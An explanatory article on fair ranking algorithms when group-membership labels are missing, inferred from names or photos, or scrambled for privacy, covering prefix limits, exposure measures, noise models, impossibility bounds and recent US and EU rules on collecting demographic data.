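# Fair Ranking When Group Membership Is Uncertain, Compared with Fair Classification

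## Fair ranking and the group labels it depends on

Fair ranking is the branch of computer science that studies how to order people, documents or images so that groups such as women or ethnic minorities get a fair share of the top places. Search engines, job sites, admissions offices and news feeds all produce ordered lists. Readers look at the first few entries far more than the rest, so an applicant on page six is unlikely to be seen. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from fair classification, which studies fairness in yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan.

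An item is whatever an algorithm ranks, such as a person, a document or an image. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups. A group label is the recorded or guessed value of that attribute for one item. Most fair ranking algorithms take a relevance score and a group label for each item as input, and treat the labels as correct.

### What a ranking is worth

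Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, write a ranking as a table of zeros and ones. There are $m$ items and $n$ positions, and the entry $R_{ij}$ is 1 if item $i$ sits at position $j$. Each position holds exactly one item, and no item appears twice. Placing item $i$ at position $j$ yields a utility $W_{ij}$, and the utility of the ranking is the sum over all the placements:

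$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} R_{ij}W_{ij}$$

In practice $W_{ij}$ is usually the item's score multiplied by a discount that shrinks with each step down the list, because a good item is more useful where people will see it. In the survey *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) divide the score at position $j$ by $\log_2(j+1)$, so the first five discounts are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. The base of the logarithm can be changed to fit how readers behave.

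Suppose five job applicants have scores of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the first three are men and the last two are women. Sorting by score gives a utility of 10 + 5.68 + 4 + 3.01 + 2.32 = 25.01, and no other order does better. This follows the Probability Ranking Principle, which has guided search engine design for decades and ranks items in decreasing order of probable relevance. Sorting by score also puts both women at the bottom, although the higher-scoring woman is only one point behind the man above her.

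### Fairness for decisions and for clusters

Most formal definitions of group fairness come from classification, and three of them are especially common. Suppose an employer's software screens 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 25 are qualified. It passes 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from A, and 20 qualified and 15 unqualified from B.

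Demographic parity requires equal pass rates, $P(\text{yes}\mid A)=P(\text{yes}\mid B)$. The software violates it, passing 50% of A and 35% of B. Equal opportunity requires equal pass rates only among the qualified, $P(\text{yes}\mid \text{qualified}, A)=P(\text{yes}\mid \text{qualified}, B)$. The software satisfies it, passing 80% of the qualified in both groups. Equalized odds also requires equal pass rates among the unqualified, and the software satisfies that too, at 20% in both groups. Passing another 15 unqualified applicants from B would achieve demographic parity but violate equalized odds, because the pass rate among B's unqualified applicants would rise to 40%. Even a perfect screener, which passed all the qualified and nobody else, would violate demographic parity here, passing 50 applicants from A and 25 from B.

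Equal opportunity and equalized odds require a record of who was actually qualified. Rankings rarely have any such record beyond the scores themselves, and Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for using demographic parity in *hyperFA*IR*. Much of the ranking literature also uses demographic parity.

American employment practice has a looser version of demographic parity, the four-fifths or 80% rule. Under guidelines dating from 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. In the screening example the ratio is 35/50, or 0.7, so the software fails. Smaller gaps can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not count if they are based on only a few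 people. Under the same guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not justify using it to rank people. Employers should also keep applicant records by sex, race and ethnic group. If they have not, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data when the group is also underrepresented in the job.

The rule's legal status is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that the guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC also planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that,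 even if the guidelines are rescinded, the statute still bans unjustified disparate impact, meaning a neutral procedure that disadvantages one group more than others. Rescission would change little for computer scientists, who use the 80% figure as a numerical threshold well outside hiring.

Clustering divides items into sets of similar ones, and its fairness criterion is balance. For two groups, a cluster's balance is the smaller group's count divided by the larger group's count. A cluster with 30 members of A and 70 of B has a balance of 30/70, or about 0.43, and an even split has a balance of 1. A fair clustering algorithm tries to keep every cluster's balance close to that of the whole pool.

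### Fairness for an ordered list

In a ranking, the most direct approach is to limit the count of each group in every prefix, that is, in the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on. Mehrotra and Vishnoi write $U_{k\ell}$ for the largest number of items from group $\ell$ that may appear in the first $k$ positions. A ranking meets the prefix constraints if

$$(\text{members of group } \ell \text{ in the top } k)\;\le\; U_{k\ell}\quad\text{for every group } \ell \text{ and every } k.$$

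*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) traces this model to Yang and Stoyanovich and to Celis and colleagues, and includes lower limits as well as upper ones. With two groups that do not overlap, an upper limit on one also sets a lower limit on the other.

The choice of $U$ is where the politics comes in. Equal representation gives each of $p$ groups the same share of every prefix, so $U_{k\ell}=\lceil k/p\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Proportional representation gives each group its share of the pool, so $U_{k\ell}=\lceil k\,|G_\ell|/m\rceil$. For the five applicants, with M for a man and W for a woman, the best rankings under each rule are these:

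| Rule | Best order | Utility | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | M10, M9, M8, W7, W6 | 25.01 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Proportional representation | M10, M9, W7, M8, W6 | 24.94 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Equal representation | M10, W7, M9, W6, M8 | 24.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Equal representation reduces utility by less than 2%. The loss is small because the scores are close together, and it would be larger if there were a wide gap between the groups.

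The last two columns use a different yardstick. Exposure is the attention an item receives, computed by giving each position a weight, and here the weights are the same discounts as before. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, made it the basis of a family of criteria, the simplest of which requires the average exposure of the two groups to be equal:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j$$

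Here $v_j$ is the weight of position $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that item $i$ lands there.

Singh and Joachims's motivating example has three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Average relevance differs by only 0.03 between the groups, but sorting by relevance gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, but by their formula it is about 45% less.

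The formula uses probabilities because no single order of three men and three women can split exposure evenly. Whichever group holds first place gets at least 1.74 of the 3.30 units available across the six positions. Singh and Joachims draw at random between two orders, which equalizes exposure on average but not in any one list that an employer sees. On a nearly identical set of scores, this lowered utility from 3.819 to 3.803. Because the constraint ignores relevance, it would produce the same mixture even if the women's relevance were close to zero. Singh and Joachims therefore also propose making each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance.

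Prefix constraints, by contrast, hold in every list, but they are coarse at the top, because group A's share of the top 1 can only be 0% or 100%. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues therefore treat a ranking as unfair only if its group counts would be improbable in a random draw without replacement from the pool. In a pool of ten with three protected candidates, the first pick has a 3/10 chance of being protected. If two of the three appear in the first five picks, the sixth has a 1/5 chance.

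### Training the scores or reordering the result

Such criteria can be built in at two main points, one of which is training. Learning to rank means training a model on past examples to score new items, which it then sorts by score. Zehlike and colleagues use eight college applicants to show how chance can distort this. A random training sample of six contains three men who all outrank three women, and a model trained on it may learn to place a man above a woman who deserves the higher place. Fairness can be added to the training as a penalty. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that minimizes its ranking error plus a constant times the squared difference between the groups' average exposure, then adapts the penalty so that only the top positions count.

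Re-ranking leaves the scores alone and reorders the finished list until it meets the requirement. LinkedIn has put a re-ranker into its recruiter search.

Zhang and colleagues argue that re-ranking loses more relevance for the same gain in fairness, because the scoring model was trained without regard to fairness. They also object that re-ranking needs a group label for every item being ranked, whereas a model trained with a fairness penalty needs labels only for its training data. Mehrotra and Vishnoi counter that fairer scores may still not produce a list that satisfies the limits. If a recruiter's top ten for a particular vacancy must include at most five members of either group, re-ranking is the safer tool.

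### A thousand applicants and a list of one hundred

Much of what follows uses the example of a vacancy that attracts 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. A recruiter sees a ranked list of 100 of them, with equal representation at every prefix. This means that, for every $k$, the top $k$ positions include at most $\lceil k/2\rceil$ applicants from either group. The limit is 5 in the top 10, 13 in the top 25 and 50 in the full list, and the two groups have equal numbers in the top $k$ whenever $k$ is even.

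The 80% rule would be much easier to satisfy. If a place on the list counts as selection, 55 members of A and 45 of B satisfy it, because the selection rates are 11% and 9%, a ratio of 0.82. The rule does not constrain the order of the list. A list with 50 members of A followed by 50 members of B has a perfect ratio of 1, yet with the logarithmic weights the listed members of B get about 38% less exposure on average than those of A. If the groups alternate, with A first, the gap is about 5%.

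Each of these calculations requires knowing who belongs to which group. The prefix limit caps the number of members, exposure is an average over members, and the training penalty compares two such averages. Now suppose the recruiter's software has no dependable labels, because applicants left the question blank, a program guessed their groups from their names, or a privacy scheme deliberately scrambled their answers. The algorithm can still produce a list with 50 recorded members of each group. But how many members of each group are really in its top 10, and can any method guarantee an answer?

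## How group labels go wrong

Group labels can be missing, guessed or deliberately scrambled. Each of these produces a different pattern of errors, and a method that handles one pattern can fail on another. In some cases, the law prohibits employers or lenders from asking people which group they belong to.

### What the law allows

American lenders usually have no group labels because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars them from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, lists exceptions in its guidance *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, including legally required monitoring and a lender's tests of its own compliance. Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders must collect this information for certain home loans, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2017), explained in an earlier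 revision of the rule. Credit card issuers therefore have to guess group membership that mortgage lenders can have on record.

That ban still stands, but the law around it changed in 2026. In April the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig thought it unclear whether courts would agree (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The change took effect on July 21. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to stop it, according to an announcement from one of the legal groups representing them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). While the rule stands, lenders have less legal reason to estimate their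 outcomes by race at all. In May the bureau also cut back a planned collection of data on small-business loans, dropping the finer categories of race and ethnicity. Lenders need not comply with that rule until January 1, 2028.

Employers have had more freedom to collect labels, and a reason to do it. Since 1966, tens of thousands of companies have had to report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The commission used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. On December 8, 2026, it voted 2-1 to end the collection (Hsu, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The reports covered workers, not applicants, so the vote doesn't directly remove labels from ranking algorithms, but it removes one reason for employers to keep such records.

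New York City also forbids employers to infer or impute an applicant's demographic data, according to *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Employers there may not use an automated hiring tool without a bias audit, under a law that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection described in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

The EU's data protection law restricts the collection of information on racial or ethnic origin, religious belief and similar matters, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of fairness methods for incomplete data. Sex is not on that list, so an employer who wants to balance men and women needs only the legal basis that any personal data requires.

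The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes recruitment software, use sensitive data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The holder may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and must delete it after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

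These terms suit an audit or a training run better than a re-ranker that looks up every applicant's ethnicity for every vacancy. To use such a re-ranker, a platform would probably have to argue that its correction of bias never ends. The rules that require providers of hiring tools to look for bias do not apply until December 2, 2027.

### Blanks, lies and clerical errors

Even where asking is legal, people may not answer. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the opposite gender because they fear discrimination, and people who leave it off health surveys because it seems irrelevant. Others answer falsely, which Mehrotra and Vishnoi call a common concern with self-reported attributes. Clerks also make mistakes. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2021) cites hospital records in which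 a patient's ethnicity is wrong or blank.

### Guessing from a name, an address or a photo

Mehrotra and Celis describe how the CFPB itself estimated borrowers' race from their last names and locations to check whether lenders complied with fair lending policy. The best-known such method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for health care data.

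BISG starts from a US Census Bureau table that gives the racial and ethnic make-up of the people who share each common surname. It then updates that figure with the person's address. For group $r$, surname $s$ and neighborhood $g$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}$$

where $P(g\mid r)$ is the share of all members of group $r$, nationwide, who live in that neighborhood.

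Suppose a country has two groups, A and B. Of the people with a certain applicant's surname, 30% belong to B and 70% to A. Her neighborhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 members of B and 1 in every 100,000 members of A. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a weight of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for B and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for A, so her probability of belonging to B is 1.2/1.9, or 0.63. If the two neighborhood rates were swapped, it would be 0.10.

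Using the make-up of the neighborhood instead, which here is 40% B, would count B's small national share twice, since the surname figure already reflects it. The probability would be 0.22, so her address would lower the estimate even though B's share of the neighborhood is nearly three times its national share.

The formula holds only if, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. An immigrant community whose members share a few surnames and live on the same few streets breaks that assumption. Census data also cover the whole population, not just the people who apply for a particular job.

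For photos, a classifier guesses the group and returns a confidence score for each possible group. Image search engines often have little other information about group membership, because pictures on the web seldom come with labels. Error rates differ between groups. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) found that commercial gender classifiers were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

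Both techniques yield a group probability, which is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 63% of the people given a 0.63 probability of belonging to B do belong to B. An analyst who rounds each probability to the likelier group loses this information and counts 100 such people as 100 members of B instead of about 63.

### Flipping labels for privacy

Randomised response introduces errors deliberately. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In the simplest version for two groups, each applicant's device reports the true group with probability $1-q$ and the other group with probability $q$, so nobody who sees the report can be sure it is true.

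With $q$ at 10%, a member of B is nine times as likely as a member of A to report B. Privacy researchers measure how much a report reveals by the natural logarithm of this ratio, called $\varepsilon$, which is about 2.2 here. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and noisier labels.

The flip rate is public, so an analyst can undo the noise in the totals. If a share $\pi$ of a pool belongs to B, the expected share reporting B is $\lambda=(1-q)\pi+q(1-\pi)$, and therefore

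$$\pi=\frac{\lambda-q}{1-2q}.$$

In the recruiter's pool of 1,000, about 500 applicants report B. The formula correctly returns 50% but does not identify those applicants.

### Models of the errors

Much of the work on fair classification with noisy group labels assumes one error rate per group, so every member of group A has the same chance of being labelled B, regardless of their other characteristics. Randomised response fits this assumption exactly, and random clerical errors come close. Classifiers that infer gender from photos violate it, because their error rates vary with skin tone among people of the same gender.

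A more detailed model gives each item its own probability of belonging to each group. BISG and calibrated classifiers produce estimates of this kind. Mehrotra and Vishnoi write $P_{i\ell}$ for the probability that item $i$ belongs to group $\ell$, and assume that these probabilities are known and that each item's membership is independent of the others'. Both assumptions hold for randomised response, but Mehrotra and Vishnoi acknowledge that in other settings the estimates may be inaccurate and the memberships correlated.

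The uncertainty in a group's count depends heavily on whether memberships are independent. Suppose 100 applicants each have a probability of 0.5 of belonging to B. If their memberships are independent, the number from B has a standard deviation of 5 and will nearly always lie between 35 and 65. If they instead come in ten blocks of ten, and each block is entirely A or entirely B, the standard deviation rises to about 16, and a count of 30 or 70 would not be unusual. An outdated census figure for one neighborhood has a similar effect, because it skews the estimates for all its residents in the same direction.

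Strategic lying calls for an adversarial model, in which the designer assumes only that at most a certain fraction of the labels are wrong and prepares for the most harmful set of errors within that limit. Suppose applicants learn that a B label moves them up the list, and in a pool of 1,000, ten members of A who each score higher than anyone in B claim to belong to B. A list that alternates between the recorded groups will give those ten every B place in its first 20 positions, so the top 20 will contain no actual members of B. Ten random label errors would barely affect the top 20.

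Statisticians classify blank answers by whether the chance of a blank depends on the missing answer. Labels are missing at random if it depends only on things the employer can see, such as which version of the form an applicant used. People who answered on the same version are then a fair guide to those who did not. Labels are missing not at random if, for example, 10% of A and 40% of B decline to answer. Of the recruiter's 1,000 applicants, 450 from A and 300 from B would answer, so B would be 40% of the respondents. Imputation, which means filling in a missing label with a guess, would assign only 100 of the 250 blanks to B if it copied that share, when 200 belong there. The employer could not detect the mistake from the recorded answers. The applicants who hide their gender for fear of discrimination fit this model.

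Sometimes there are no labels at all, as with credit card applicants in the United States or most images on the web. If names, addresses or pictures are available, an analyst can estimate group probabilities from them. Otherwise the designer needs a definition of fairness that doesn't require group labels, such as protecting whichever part of the population fares worst.

### Why errors concentrate at the top

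Randomised response looks like the easiest case, since every label has the same 10% chance of being flipped. In the recruiter's pool, 450 members of B and 50 members of A would be labelled B, so 10% of the B labels would be wrong.

Now suppose that the 100 highest scorers are 90 members of A and 10 of B. On average, 9 of the 90 from A are mislabeled B, and 9 of the 10 from B keep their true label. So 9 of the 18 B labels at the top are wrong, an error rate of 50%, which is five times the rate in the pool. Only one of the 82 A labels is wrong. Labels flip at the same rate at every score, but the top 100 has nine times as many members of A as of B whose labels could flip.

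The same calculation works at any score. If $\pi(w)$ is the share of B among applicants with score $w$, then

$$P(B\mid \text{label }B,\,w)=\frac{0.9\,\pi(w)}{0.9\,\pi(w)+0.1\,(1-\pi(w))}.$$

| Share of B among applicants with similar scores | Chance that a B label is right | Chance that an A label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 32% | 99% |
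| 1% | 8% | over 99% |

This is serious for a ranked list because the highest scorers fill the first places. A list that alternates between the recorded groups would place all 18 of those B labels in its first 36 positions. Those positions would look evenly split but include about 9 members of B instead of 18.

Mehrotra and Celis use a similar example to argue against what they call group-level noise models, which give every item with the same recorded label the same probability of belonging to B. They point out that if most of A outscores most of B and the pool is much larger than the selection, most of the top-scoring items labelled B will actually belong to A. In the recruiter's case, a group-level model would give each item labelled B a 90% probability of belonging to B and each item labelled A a 10% probability. It would therefore predict about 24 members of B among the top 100, when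 there are 10. Mehrotra and Celis instead define each item's probability conditional on its score, its recorded label and its other attributes. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's ranking algorithm takes the probabilities as given, so this conditioning has to be done beforehand.

With randomised response, the true share of group B can be estimated from the noisy labels. Of the top 100 applicants, 18 have a B label, and the correction formula gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80, or 10%. Because the flips are random, that estimate of ten people is uncertain by about four in either direction. For the top 10 alone, the uncertainty is a little over one person, and the true number may be only one.

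BISG probabilities need correcting for who applies and who ranks highly. The applicant's 0.63 probability of belonging to B was right for someone drawn from the whole country, where B is one-seventh of the population. Half of the recruiter's applicants come from B, so members of B were six times as likely to apply as members of A, and this raises her probability to 0.91. But 18% of the applicants from A reached the top 100, against 2% of those from B, so if she is in the top 100, her probability falls to 0.53. Both corrections assume that, within each group, surname and address are unrelated to who applies or scores well, which is doubtful because neighborhoods differ in their schools.

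One drawback of conditioning on the score is that a strong applicant who truthfully reported B will count as only half a member of B, because so many applicants with the same label and similar scores are from A. Ignoring the score would avoid this, but the recruiter would then overestimate how many members of B were on the list.

### Uncertainty about merit

This holds even if the score is a poor measure of merit or is biased against B, because the probabilities depend on the score that the software actually uses. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) addresses the separate question of whether an applicant deserves her score.

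Suppose one applicant is certainly worth 8 points, and another is equally likely to be worth 10 or 5. Sorting by expected value always puts the first applicant on top, because 8 is more than 7.5, even though the second has a 50% chance of being better. Singh, Kempe and Joachims propose that an item's chance of a place in the top $k$ should be at least some fixed fraction of the probability that it belongs there on merit. If that fraction is 1, each applicant comes first in half of the lists.

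Mehrotra and Vishnoi instead treat the scores as known and the groups as uncertain, and leave inaccurate scores to other work. Singh, Kempe and Joachims propose a rule that needs no group labels, but because it doesn't use them, it cannot guarantee the recruiter any particular number of members of B in the top 10.

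## What an ordered list requires beyond a decision or an unordered set

Fairness in classification is about rates across a population, and uncertainty about individuals mostly averages out when the population is large. Suppose a bank approves 5,000 loans and knows only that each borrower is equally likely to belong to group A or group B. B's share of the approvals will almost certainly lie between 48% and 52%.

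An unordered selection, such as 100 applicants invited to a test, has one count per group. The recruiter's ranked list of 100 has a count per group at each of its 100 prefixes, and the limits apply to all of them at once. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that fairness definitions written for classifiers "transfer imperfectly" to hiring software, because the software returns an ordered shortlist instead of a separate decision on each applicant.

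### A count at every prefix

In January 2017, a search for an economist on XING, a job platform popular in German-speaking countries, ranked a woman first, followed by nine men. Women made up 10% of the top ten and 27% of the top 40, so the share a recruiter saw depended on how far down the list they read. A search for a copywriter gave the same percentages, but the only woman in the top ten was seventh.

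In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) collected these lists and proposed testing every prefix. The employer chooses a minimum share for the protected group, say 40%. The list fails if, at any prefix, the group has so few members that random draws with a 40% chance of success would produce that few or fewer at most 10% of the time. This requires at least one woman in the top 5 and two in the top 9. The two lists have the same gender balance as unordered sets of ten, but the copywriter list first fails at the fifth position and the economist list at the ninth.

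Checking every prefix also gives a fair list many chances to fail by bad luck, so each check must be stricter. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues calculated how strict for a pool of 100 candidates, 30 of them protected. To reject no more than 10% of randomly drawn orders, the employer can count a shortfall at any one prefix against the list only if that shortfall had at most a 1.59% chance of arising.

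One test used a ranking of 56 university students by grades, 58% of whom came from poorer families. The poorer students were underrepresented everywhere except at the very top, and a random order would underrepresent them this much only 4.11% of the time. Checking only the first few places would have missed this.

All these tests assume that the labels are right. If the recruiter has no useful labels, and each applicant in the top 10 is equally likely to belong to either group, the chance that the ten split five and five is 25%. The chance that they also meet the limit of $\lceil k/2\rceil$ at every prefix is 3%, because each successive pair must contain one member of each group, which has probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$. For the full list of 100, the two chances are 8% and about one in a quadrillion.

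### Small prefixes defeat averaging

Exact balance is a severe standard, so consider a looser one. If every applicant is equally likely to be in either group, the chance that one group takes at least 70% of the top $k$ depends heavily on $k$:

| Top $k$ | Chance that one group holds at least 70% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | under 0.01% |

Better labels reduce these chances but don't eliminate them. Suppose the top 10 contains five recorded members of each group, and each label independently has a 90% chance of being right. There is a 10% chance that one group actually holds at least seven places. With the same accuracy, in a top 2 with one recorded member of each group, there is an 18% chance that both people belong to the same group.

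The problem comes from small numbers and would affect an unordered shortlist of two just as much. Mehrotra and Celis could promise a small error for large unordered selections because a designer who selects 100 people without ordering them can avoid small numbers. Ranking those 100 people always involves small numbers, since the list starts with a top 1, a top 2 and a top 3.

### No single tolerance works at every position

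An employer could respond by letting each group exceed its limit by a fraction $\rho$, so that $\rho=0.1$ allows 10% overshoot. Mehrotra and Vishnoi say that a ranking satisfies $(\rho,\delta)$-equal representation if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no group has more than $\frac{k}{2}(1+\rho)$ members in the top $k$, for every $k$. Here $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the employer will accept. They prove that if every item has a probability of 1/2 of belonging to each of two groups, no ranking satisfies this when $\rho$ is below 1 and $\delta$ is below 1/2.

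The proof needs only the first two names on the list. Both belong to A with probability 1/4, and both belong to B with probability 1/4. In either case, one group has two members where its limit is one, which is an overshoot of 100%, more than any $\rho$ below 1 allows. So every ranking breaks the promise at least half the time. Shuffling the list at random does not help, because the argument applies to each order that the shuffle could produce. (Mehrotra and Vishnoi state the result for $\delta$ up to and including 1/2, but the proof covers only values below 1/2.)

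Probabilities of exactly 1/2 are an extreme case. The 90% labels above reduce the failure rate at the second position from 50% to 18%, which is still far above the 5% that an employer might tolerate. Reaching 5% would require each label to be right about 97.5% of the time. Labels with a 10% error rate in the pool can also be wrong half the time among high scorers, as in the earlier example of randomised response.

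Mehrotra and Vishnoi therefore give each position its own tolerance, $\varepsilon_k$. A ranking satisfies their $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-constraint if

$$\Pr\Big[\text{members of } \ell \text{ in the top } k \le U_{k\ell}(1+\varepsilon_k)\ \text{ for every } \ell \text{ and } k\Big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $U_{k\ell}$ is the original limit for group $\ell$ at position $k$, and the probability is over who really belongs to which group. The designer can then set a large tolerance for the first few places and a small one further down. Setting $\varepsilon_2=1$ amounts to promising nothing about the top 2.

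The test of Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues already allowed similar slack for lists with known labels. With a required share of 50%, the first woman must appear by position 4, the second by position 7 and the third by position 9, according to *FairSearch* (2019), which presents a software tool built on the test. The minimum shares at those positions are 25%, 29% and 33%, and the same arithmetic gives 44% for the top 100, before any correction for repeated testing. This slack allows for chance in a fair draw, whereas Mehrotra and Vishnoi's allows for uncertainty about who belongs to which group. An employer who wanted to allow for both would need a wider margin than either.

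### How small the tolerances can be

Mehrotra and Vishnoi also prove a lower bound on the tolerance at each position. For some group probabilities, no ranking can satisfy the constraint if, at any position $k$, the tolerance is at most 1 and

$$\varepsilon_k<\sqrt{\frac{1}{2U_{k\ell}}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}}$$

for some group $\ell$.

The proof takes a position $k$ and a group whose limit there is $U$, and gives every item in the pool the same probability, $U/k$, of belonging to that group. Every order is then equally good. The number of group members in the top $k$ is the sum of $k$ independent draws, with an average of $U$. By a standard result on such sums, the chance of exceeding this average by a fraction $\varepsilon$ or more is at least $\frac14 e^{-2\varepsilon^2U}$. If this value is larger than $\delta$, the ranking fails too often. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

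Suppose four groups have equal representation and the employer accepts a 5% chance of failure. In the top 20, each group's limit is 5, and the bound is $\sqrt{\ln(5)/10}$, or 0.40. This means no algorithm can guarantee, for every pool, that a group will exceed its limit by less than about 40%. In the top 100, where the limit is 25, the bound is 18%. Halving the tolerance requires a prefix four times as long. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's algorithm, which uses group probabilities, comes within logarithmic factors of the bound.

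The proof relies on a result about sums that holds only if the average is at most $k/4$, so it covers only limits up to $k/4$. Equal representation meets this condition with four or more groups, and proportional representation meets it if some group makes up no more than about a quarter of the pool. The proof does not cover the recruiter's two equal groups, whose limits are $k/2$.

The case of two equal groups is easy to calculate directly, because the number of members of B in the top $k$ behaves like the number of heads in $k$ coin tosses. The table gives the smallest overshoot an employer must allow to be 95% sure about one prefix when the labels carry no information. The exact figure for four groups tracks only one of those groups.

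| Top $k$ | Two groups, exact | Four groups, lower bound | Four groups, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 63% | 100% |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 20% | 18% | 28% |

With two groups, the recruiter must allow for up to 14 members of one group in the top 20 and up to 60 in the full list. For four groups, the general bound is too low, because the actual requirement in the top 20 is 60%. These figures apply to each prefix separately, and a guarantee covering all prefixes at once would need at least as large an allowance.

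This is the worst case. If the group labels are nearly always right, the counts vary little, and much tighter guarantees are possible. The bound matters most for image search without labels, or when surnames and addresses are weak evidence of group membership.

### First place is worth more than tenth

The top tens for economist and copywriter each include one woman, and the two women count equally if order is ignored. But with logarithmic weights, the economist in first place gets three times as much exposure as the copywriter in seventh (1 versus 0.33). Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, say that ranking differs from classification because only one item can hold each position and people are more likely to look at higher positions. People click on top results more often even when those results are irrelevant.

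Exposure might seem to solve the problem of small prefixes, because it adds up attention over the whole list. As Zehlike and colleagues point out in their survey, a list that fails a prefix test at one position cannot make up for it later, whereas exposure lower down can compensate for a poor start. But a weighted sum averages over fewer people than it appears to, because a few high positions dominate it. For position weights $v_j$, the effective number of positions is

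$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}.$$

The quantity $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the length of the list if all the weights are equal, and 1 if one position has all the weight. When each person is equally likely to belong to either group, B's share of the exposure has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}})$, the same as for B's share of an unordered set of $n_{\text{eff}}$ people.

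| Weight of position $j$ | Top 10 acts like | Top 100 acts like |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10 | 100 |
| $0.985^{\,j-1}$ | 10 | 84 |
| $1/\log_2(j+1)$ | 8.3 | 79 |
| $1/j$ | 5.5 | 16 |

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) chose the curve in the second row for their experiments in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*. They consider the logarithmic discount unrealistically slow, and their own curve approaches zero around position 300. Within the top 10, though, their curve is flatter, so it loses almost none of the benefit of averaging. The $1/j$ weights fall fastest at the top and lose the most. Under them, B's share of the exposure in a list of 100 has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for a plain headcount, so a share of 30% or 70% would not be surprising.

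Mehrotra and Vishnoi extend their guarantee to weighted limits of this kind, provided each group's limit is at least a fixed fraction of $k$. A smaller fraction gives a looser guarantee. With $1/j$ weights, half of the total exposure is 1.5 units in the top 10 and 2.6 units in the top 100, so the fraction falls from 15% of $k$ to under 3%.

Position may also be a poor measure of what people gain from a ranking. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review of the field, argues that exposure often does not translate into benefit for the people on the list. For the recruiter, the number of interviews is what matters, and a weighting curve is only a guess at how that number depends on position.

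### One applicant's rise is another's fall

People compete for places in any selection of fixed size, as they do in a ranking, but an error in one label affects more people in a ranked list. Suppose the software wrongly labels the top-scoring member of A as a member of B. In a classifier with a fixed threshold for each group, only that person's decision can change. In a selection of 50 recorded members from each group, that person takes one of B's places, and the lowest-scoring member of B who would have been selected drops out.

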